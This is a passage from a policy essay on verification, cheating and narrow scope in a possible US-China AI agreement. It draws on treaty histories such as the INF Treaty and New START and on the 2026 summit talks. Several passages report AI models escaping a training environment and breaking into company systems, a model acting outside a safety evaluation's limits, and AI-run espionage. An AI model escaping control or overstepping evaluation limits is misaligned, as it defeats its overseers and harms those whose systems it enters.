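| Iran nuclear deal | 51% | 84% |
| INF Treaty | 73% | 74% |
| Open Skies Treaty | 68% | 75% |

Riehl reports only averages across the four groups, so the Open Skies figures show how divided Americans were but not whether either argument persuaded anyone. They suggest that a president who leaves a treaty will mostly disappoint people who already vote for the other party.

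Leaders who abandon an agreement can also turn their supporters against it. In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe an experiment from early January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration. They told some Americans that experts expected the United States to leave the Paris agreement, and others that it would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told to expect a withdrawal supported the agreement less, and the effect was strongest among Republicans.

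After Trump announced the withdrawal, the researchers contacted some of the same people again and found that Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, since other news in those weeks could have contributed. Still, both results count against the idea of an audience cost. As far as these answers show, Trump's supporters thought less of the agreement rather than less of him for leaving it.

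Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that Americans became more supportive of complying with the Paris agreement when foreign countries shamed the United States over it. Americans probably would not react as well to Chinese criticism of an American AI laboratory, because many would see it as an attempt to slow a competitor. In a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans, most said that American leadership in AI was crucial. Chaudoin found that pointing out a broken agreement did least to change the minds of people with opinions that firm.

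### How publics respond when another country fails

Arias and Bassan-Nygate also ran an experiment in Argentina. Some participants read about the American exit from the Paris agreement, some read that Argentina itself might leave it, and the rest read only background information. News of the American exit slightly weakened concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, for international law or for other institutions. The prospect of Argentina's own exit did more damage and seems to have lowered support for human rights and security institutions too.

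Good Authority presents the Argentine result as good news, because one large country's departure did not turn people abroad against the Paris agreement. But the researchers asked about treaties and institutions, so the result does not show that Argentines still trusted the United States. Someone could still support the agreement while deciding never to rely on a US commitment again.

In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer asked 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements. Participants first saw randomly assigned information about coal use, which in some versions showed that the other country or Britain was burning more.

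Bad news about other countries hardly affected the Chinese participants. It affected Americans somewhat more, but support for the most popular agreement stayed above 75 per cent. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became keener to include China and more favourable to an agreement with a formal legal basis. Mattes found that governments treated unreliable allies in much the same way, accepting them on stricter terms.

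This is encouraging for an AI agreement, but climate is an easier case. A country that cuts its coal use gets cleaner air even if its rival does nothing, whereas a country that caps its training runs alone may fall behind. Burning more coal also doesn't necessarily break a commitment. Most of the Chinese participants who saw figures on China's rising coal use misread them, although excluding these participants made little difference to the results.

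*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports an experiment on attitudes to AI itself, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between proposals for regulation that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all countries combined, people were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. They also preferred international rules, by about 3 points, and this preference was clearer for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing.

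Britons, Germans, Indians, Brazilians and South Africans all favoured international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in these two leading AI powers are protecting a competitive position. The proposals participants judged did not name a partner or describe its record, so some Americans who were indifferent to international rules in general might welcome a deal that bound China, and others might reject any deal that relied on China keeping its word.

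## Case histories of treaties broken by rivals

Opponents of an AI treaty usually argue from history, recalling that Japan withdrew from the naval treaties between the world wars and that the Soviet Union built biological weapons after promising not to. Statistics on the average treaty cannot rebut this argument because it depends on the details of each case: how the parties checked compliance, how long a breach stayed hidden, and how the other side responded once it found out.

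### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. A 1930 treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. Governments told each other the size of new ships, but no foreign inspector could board and measure them, and Japan built several cruisers heavier than it declared. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and from 1937 the limits no longer applied to it.

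*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats Japan's exit from the naval treaty as a warning. In its account, the other members had spent years planning their navies around limits that their rival no longer recognised.

The treaty probably did less harm than that. For most of the period the American navy was smaller than the treaty allowed, because Congress would not pay for more ships. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that let them build larger battleships if a country outside it did. They used that right in 1938, within months of Japan starting work on the giant battleship *Yamato*. The 1922 ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific is a better complaint, because it left Guam and the Philippines weakly defended. But Congress refused to fund work on Guam's harbour in 1939, two years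 after the ban ended.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's first draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to testimony by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). Leitenberg adds that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed. The Soviet government therefore signed in bad faith, and because the treaty required no proof of compliance, signing gave no indication of its plans.

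The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in March 1975. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme used five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories with civilian cover. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Outsiders learned the programme's true size only from defectors. The first, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the breach began, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The second, Ken Alibek, left in autumn 1992.

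The Soviet Union suffered little for its banned biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States pressed its leaders in private, and in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Russia then allowed visits to some civilian sites, but that arrangement broke down within a few years and the military laboratories stayed closed. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, called the present position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because outsiders do not know what has happened in those laboratories since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists reviews their book in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

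The same review mentions a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own germ-weapons programme. President Richard Nixon had renounced it in 1969, but without inspections the United States could not show this convincingly. The belief helped drive the Soviet programme. Verification would have helped the honest party too, yet the United States later opposed it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the American government rejected a proposed verification method because inspectors might learn companies' secrets, a worry that American AI developers would share.

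### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty had much stricter checks. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side inspected the other's bases at short notice and kept a continuous watch outside one of its missile factories. The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in May 2001.

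American intelligence agencies believe that by the mid-2000s Russia had begun developing the 9M729, a missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the text of a 2018 briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

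By 2008, American officials were concerned that Russia might be developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They raised this with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation and, by American accounts, deployed the missile in December 2016. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States published its name in late 2017, and still insisted that its range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. The two sides met twice in the commission that the treaty had set up for such disputes, but made no progress.

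Russia also had complaints, chiefly about American missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 it offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that those launchers could not be converted. The United States refused and told Russia to destroy the missile. The United States left the treaty that August and, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned 16 days later. The test used a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, though the Pentagon said the Romanian version was different. The test gives the Russian complaint some technical basis, but it doesn't prove an earlier American breach.

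The United States discovered this breach without inspectors, and far sooner than it had discovered the Soviet germ-weapons programme, but it had no good response. Six years of meetings and accusations did not persuade Russia to give up the missile, and when the United States left the treaty, Russia was free to build as many as it wanted.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, where it could make material for bombs. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors of a less dangerous type by a target date of 2003, and steps towards normal relations. International inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years.

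Meanwhile North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium, which is another way to make a bomb. The framework covered enrichment only through a reference to an earlier pledge between the two Koreas. The United States also fell short. Its oil shipments often arrived late, it kept most of its sanctions until 2000, and builders did not pour concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. They said its diplomats admitted to the programme, which North Korea then denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and extracted plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

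In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. The Americans had been right about its aims, although in 2002 they had probably overestimated its progress. Their response still looks like a mistake, because they let a working, inspected freeze collapse over a second programme that was years from producing anything. Two governments facing a partial breach of an AI agreement could easily do the same, for example by cancelling all inspections over one undeclared data centre.

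### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They arranged regular talks between ministers but no inspections. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen steeply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The pledge can therefore explain only part of the improvement. Similarly, IMF members had often removed their payment restrictions before they signed Article VIII.

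In late 2018 American officials said that China was breaking its pledge against cyber theft, and prosecutors charged two hackers whom they tied to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The dispute was almost impossible to settle because the pledge forbade theft only if the government meant to give its companies an advantage. Investigators can sometimes trace a break-in to a government, but the United States also had to prove that motive. The distillation dispute of 2026 has a similar difficulty, since American agencies say only that the Chinese government probably knew what its firms were doing.

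### Open Skies and New START

Riehl reports that when Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, officials blamed repeated Russian violations. Russia had restricted flights over its Kaliningrad region and near its border with Georgia, and the United States had responded by limiting Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. Neither side could hide these restrictions, because aircrews knew at once where they could not fly. The American exit took effect in November 2020. After the presidency changed parties, Joe Biden's administration extended New START, as Riehl had expected of a Democratic president, but decided not to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. Russia left in December 2021.

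New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how the two countries checked compliance. Twice a year, each declared how many warheads it had at every missile and submarine base. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, pick one missile and count its warheads. These inspections made a false declaration risky.

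New START worked for most of the time it was in force. In 2020 the American government judged both the United States and Russia to be in full compliance. That year the two countries paused inspections because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia returned. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

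Russia said that it would still keep to the limits. The State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia did not greatly exceed them in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement came from satellites and other intelligence, not from inspectors. By the American account, then, Russia openly broke the verification rules but largely kept to the limits. A cap on training compute could decay in the same way, and a government that could no longer count the other side's chips would have to decide how much that loss of verification mattered.

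New START expired on 5 February 2026, the last date its text allowed. Russia had violated its verification rules, but neither side had withdrawn. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, as *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (Libertarian Institute, 2026) reports.

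The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the number of deployed warheads could nearly double if each side fully loaded every missile and bomber. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, submarines many months, and land-based missiles longer. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of letting the treaty lapse so that it could use this capacity, though he acknowledged that Washington had not announced any increase (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026, in Russian).

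In August, six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China has little reason to want limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, by the figures in the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

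### The case for signing nothing

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should refuse any treaty limiting AI. Their first argument is that Washington and Beijing want different world orders and both regard AI as a source of power, so each will evade any rule that truly restrains it. They follow the strategist Colin Gray, who held in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms limits that matter only when they are friendly enough not to need them.

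Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons for China's calls for international rules on AI. The first is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The second is that it intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty, because courts and officials enforce the law, whereas the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. They note that in November 2025 Anthropic attributed a largely automated espionage campaign, run on its own Claude model, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China had published its plan for global AI governance a few months earlier.

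Critics of arms control point out that Germany's neighbours knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. During the Cold War, they say, the United States relied on the word of deceptive opponents while its own institutions prevented it from cheating. A country that obeys a weapons ban also stops learning about the weapon, while violators keep learning. These critics add that agreements can spread a technology. Under the American "Atoms for Peace" policy of 1953, some of the equipment and training that countries received for civilian use ended up in weapons programmes.

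Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They also think outsiders could never verify a limit on AI, and R Street agrees.

R Street reaches a milder conclusion. It supports talks, voluntary norms and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline, but not enforceable limits, because a state can lose out if a rival leaves a treaty openly, as Japan did, or stays in and cheats, as the Soviet Union did. It worries that talks will turn into negotiations over limits because politicians want something to announce after a summit, especially when the Treasury, rather than technical experts, leads the American side.

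Some members of Congress reason the same way about nuclear weapons. Mast (2026), the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the secretary of state that Russia had exploited New START's terms while the treaty constrained the United States.

### How far the cases support it

All seven agreements attracted attention because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often treaties fail. Few people remember the disputes that negotiators settled. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States and Russia resolved their disagreements under the first START treaty through diplomacy and the treaty's own commission. Some of the treaties achieved much before they failed. The INF Treaty removed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, well before Russia began work on the 9M729. Opponents who cite these failures against a new treaty also need to show that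 the honest party would have done better without the treaty that was broken.

It is hard to show that the honest parties would have been better off without these treaties. The Soviet leadership had approved its germ-weapons programme before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States had given up such weapons for its own reasons, so both countries would probably have behaved much the same without the treaty. When Russia broke the INF Treaty, the United States still had its missiles at sea and on aircraft, which the treaty allowed. The honest parties lost some time and dignity, but neither breach gave the violator a decisive advantage. Opponents can fairly reply that AI may be different, because a secret lead of a year or two might prove permanent.

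Weak checking explains much of the delay in discovering breaches.

| Agreement | On-site checks when the trouble began | Time before the other side knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | None | Japan gave two years' notice of its exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | About 14 years to learn the programme's size |
| INF Treaty | Ended in 2001 | A few years to suspect, up to ten to accuse in public |
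| Agreed Framework | At the plutonium site only | Probably several years |
| 2015 trade-secrets pledge | None | Up to three years to accuse in public |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | None |
| New START | Paused since 2020 | None for the refusal of inspections; the warhead count remains uncertain |

None of the secret breaches took place at a site that inspectors were visiting at the time. This is only partly encouraging, because a state that cheats will choose a site that inspectors don't visit. North Korea, for example, kept its promise at Yongbyon while working on uranium elsewhere.

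Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case about what happens after a violation is discovered. Germany's neighbours knew about its rearmament, and the United States knew about the Russian missile for years before Russia deployed it. Neither violation met a response strong enough to change the offender's mind, and better inspections would not have fixed that.

Their alternative, a policy of denial, has a similar weakness. They describe how smugglers allegedly misled suppliers about where restricted Nvidia chips were going, and how at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the American government cannot track chips well enough to enforce its export controls, it would struggle to police a treaty, but under a policy of denial China would still get some chips. It would also be free to do anything a treaty would have banned.

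### Distrust in both directions

Chinese officials have their own complaints of broken commitments, the oldest of which concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. China's Foreign Ministry regularly accuses the United States of violating that promise. American officials reply that the communiqué was a statement of policy and depended on China's seeking a peaceful settlement. As in the dispute over trade secrets, but with the roles reversed, one government accuses the other of abandoning a political pledge that the accused government reads more narrowly.

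China held nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing the arms sales. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said the United States "must respect China's core interests" before talks could resume. An AI agreement could break down for the same reason, even if neither side breached it.

Chinese officials also object to American withdrawals. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying accused it of ignoring its commitments to seek a military advantage. The treaty had served China's interests by keeping American intermediate-range missiles out of Asia while leaving China free to build its own. Liang reports that after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, urged Washington to accept the Russian offer and called the United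 States the "culprit" for a worsening arms race. China's own arsenal was growing fast at the time.

China's record in arms control is short because it has accepted few limits. American officials allege that it has resumed nuclear testing, and the two governments discussed the accusation quietly in 2026. Britain says China has breached the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong, which China denies. In trade, Dodge and Hochberg accuse China of taking the benefits of agreements and using state power to escape the obligations. China has usually changed the measures that WTO panels ruled against, although critics say it often protects the same industries by other means. The United States has weakened WTO enforcement more directly by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which has left the organisation unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

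On the public evidence, Russia has the worst record of secretly violating arms agreements, while the United States has openly withdrawn from more agreements than Russia has. A Chinese negotiator who has watched the United States leave the ABM Treaty, the Paris agreement and the Iran nuclear deal will not be reassured by the claim that American institutions rule out cheating.

### Unequal enforcement at home

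Dodge and Hochberg's claim about domestic enforcement holds up best against these objections. Thousands of people worked in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, yet it stayed largely hidden until one of its directors fled abroad. No Soviet court, newspaper or legislator could expose it. An American government would find it much harder to keep such a secret. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin for five years after Nixon ordered its destruction. A Chinese developer that secretly exceeded a training cap with the Party's approval would face no comparable scrutiny at home.

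The inequality is smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because American law does not automatically turn international promises into rules for companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law implementing them. A political pledge like the one on military AI binds no American company. American law also does little to stop a president from leaving a treaty openly, and presidents have usually done so without a vote in Congress.

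China's leaders have ample power to make Chinese companies obey. If they wanted to comply with a cap, they could probably enforce it faster than Washington could. But compliance would depend on their wanting to, and foreigners would have few independent ways to tell whether they did. Even if an agreement gave both countries identical duties, the United States would therefore need more evidence from inside China than China would need from inside the United States.

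The inequality matters far more for a training cap than for incident reports, so R Street can oppose every binding limit and still want a hotline without contradicting itself.

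## Narrow scope: what distrustful states can agree on first

R Street's preference for a hotline over a treaty has a precedent. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line between their capitals. In August they signed a ban on some nuclear tests, though both went on building weapons. These agreements were narrow in scope, covering few activities, and governments that distrust each other have several reasons to start with agreements like these.

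### Why covering less can help

Each obligation in an agreement gives the parties something to dispute. If each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a good-faith dispute in any year, an agreement with two obligations has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one dispute a year, and one with ten has about a 40 per cent chance. Between distrustful governments, a dispute over one subject can end cooperation on another, as happened when the United States confronted North Korea over uranium and lost a working freeze on plutonium.

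Narrow scope can also remove the obligations that a government would most like to break. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that cheats on a training cap gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it complies only if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. Suppose the two states also agree to warn each other of AI incidents. A state that hides an incident gains 0.1 at once but loses 0.5 in every later year because the warnings stop, so it keeps this promise if δ is at least 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A government with a δ of 0.4 would therefore give honest warnings but cheat on the cap. If one agreement covered both subjects and any breach ended all of it, the threshold would be 2.1/4.6, or about 0.46, and the same government would break both promises.

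Making an agreement smaller does not help by itself, because if the gain from cheating and the later loss both fall by half, the threshold stays the same. Negotiators instead have to drop the subjects on which the temptation to cheat is large compared with the benefit of cooperating. Bundling subjects sometimes works better. For example, a government with a δ of 0.48 would break a separate cap but keep the combined agreement.

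A breach of a narrow rule can also be easier to recognise, which, as Blandford argued, helps other countries agree on a response. For example, deciding whether a country has exploded a nuclear bomb in the air requires no legal interpretation.

Finally, a narrow agreement may expose fewer secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses, which could be exploited in a war. Inspecting missile silos carries little of this risk because they are large, fixed and recognisable from a distance. Biotechnology carries much more, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may hold many unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. Foreign monitors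 could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work.

### Narrow does not mean shallow

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about easy promises concerns depth, meaning how much an agreement requires. An agreement can be narrow in scope, covering very few activities, and still require a great deal.

| | Shallow | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
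| Narrow | A hotline between two capitals | The INF Treaty, which eliminated one class of missiles |
| Broad | The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, called for safe AI | The WTO agreements, with binding rules on goods, services and intellectual property |

An AI agreement could be narrow and deep too. Suppose both governments forbade developers to publish the parameters of any model that gave substantial help with making biological weapons. The rule would cover nothing else, but several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, let anyone download their models, so they might have to change their business considerably. Foreigners could check compliance by downloading a published model and testing it, without visiting a data centre. The rule would affect American companies less, because most of them keep the parameters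 of their best models private, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

### The test ban of 1963

In early 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air, under water or in space from far away. Seismometers could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the American government wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Daley, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how to word the treaty.

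Daley argues that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than seismology. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. Opponents of a full ban pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so the scientific evidence narrowed the argument without settling it. Supporters could reply that muffling was difficult and that a cheater risked a great deal if caught.

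The three governments gave up on the full ban and prohibited tests everywhere except underground. They needed no inspectors for this. American aircraft already sampled the air for radioactive dust, and in October 1963 the United States launched its first Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear explosions in space. Debris from some underground tests drifted abroad, which the treaty forbade, and the United States and the Soviet Union complained to each other about it, but after the treaty both tested only underground.

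Within its narrow scope, the ban prohibited something both countries had been doing on a large scale. In 1961 and 1962 they had set off well over a hundred nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including the largest in history. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and fell by about 95 per cent by the end of the century. The treaty wasn't the only reason for the drop, because both countries had already stopped atmospheric tests by the end of 1962. But they had also stopped in 1958, under an informal moratorium that the Soviet Union abandoned in 1961, whereas the pause they wrote into a treaty lasted.

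Meanwhile, testing moved underground. President John F. Kennedy promised to continue underground tests vigorously to win over senators who feared falling behind. After signing, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted nearly 1,200 more tests, about twice as many as in all the years before, and used them to develop new generations of warheads. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

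The treaty therefore did much to protect public health but little to restrain weapons. The gap in its coverage made it easier to accept, since a government gives up less when it can move a forbidden activity elsewhere. But the partial ban may also have made a full ban harder to get, because public fear of fallout had pushed governments to stop testing, and much of that pressure faded once the danger receded. A treaty against all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

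### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far chosen subjects much less demanding than nuclear tests. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The two governments had last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks focused on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

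The two governments recorded the results of that visit in separate statements. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each statement announces a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

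The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They had only agreed to sign it, and the Chinese statement gave few details.

It is unclear outside the two governments how the AI incident channel is meant to work. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

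The definition matters because such incidents already occur. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how a large group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment in July and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Later, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. It is unclear whether Washington or Beijing would have had to report either case. Bessent said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings. If that is all the channel provides, a government could keep quiet about an incident without breaking a promise.

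In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

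There is even less evidence for the understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes a third version from Bessent's interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's description but does not confirm it. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so in their published accounts.

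Compliance with a signed agreement on military decisions would still be almost impossible to verify. After a missile strike, foreign observers cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. An officer who approves a hundred computer recommendations an hour is only nominally involved. Armed forces could also build a weapon that waits for human approval in peacetime, then change its software in war so that it acts without approval.

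By 5 December 2026, neither government appeared to have published an account of a November session of the dialogue or announced that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have less time for AI because of tariff cuts and a trade truce that runs only until 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an incident channel also has to work under other leaders. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the new stability last.

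### Which subjects to try first

The table ranks five subjects from these talks, or from proposals for later ones, by how suitable they are for a first agreement. The ranking is a judgement. Because trust is low, it gives most weight to how much a state could gain by cheating.

| Rank | Subject | Gain from cheating | Ease of checking | Value if kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Incident alerts | Small | Moderate | Moderate |
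| 2 | Shared testing methods | Small | Easy | Modest at first |
| 3 | Declaring large training runs | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| 4 | Human control of military AI | Small for nuclear launch, large in fast combat | Very hard | High |
| 5 | Limits on development | Possibly decisive | Hard | Highest |

Incident alerts come first because a government that hides an incident usually gains only some secrecy, and the victims of an attack by an escaped AI agent may discover it anyway. An early warning could give them hours to disconnect their systems. The two governments would need to define a reportable incident and set a deadline to turn the September channel into an obligation. For example, each could promise to warn the other within six hours of learning that an AI system had entered foreign computers and that its developer could not shut it down. Both sides could then recognise a late warning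 as a breach.

Governments can check shared testing methods simply by running them. Leaked secrets are a bigger danger than cheating, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge required to build one. Tests of whether a model tries to escape its controls would be safer to share first. Without common tests, each government would decide for itself which models counted as "dangerous" under a later agreement.

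Daley explores a more ambitious bargain in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and ban undeclared ones. Developers could still train models of any size, so a government that hid a run would gain surprise but no extra computing power. That makes cheating less tempting than it would be under a cap. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a brief lead to become permanent. If a lead could last, the leading country would lose by warning its rival. Monitors would also have to catch an undeclared run before it finished, because after that the developer could copy the model and hide it.

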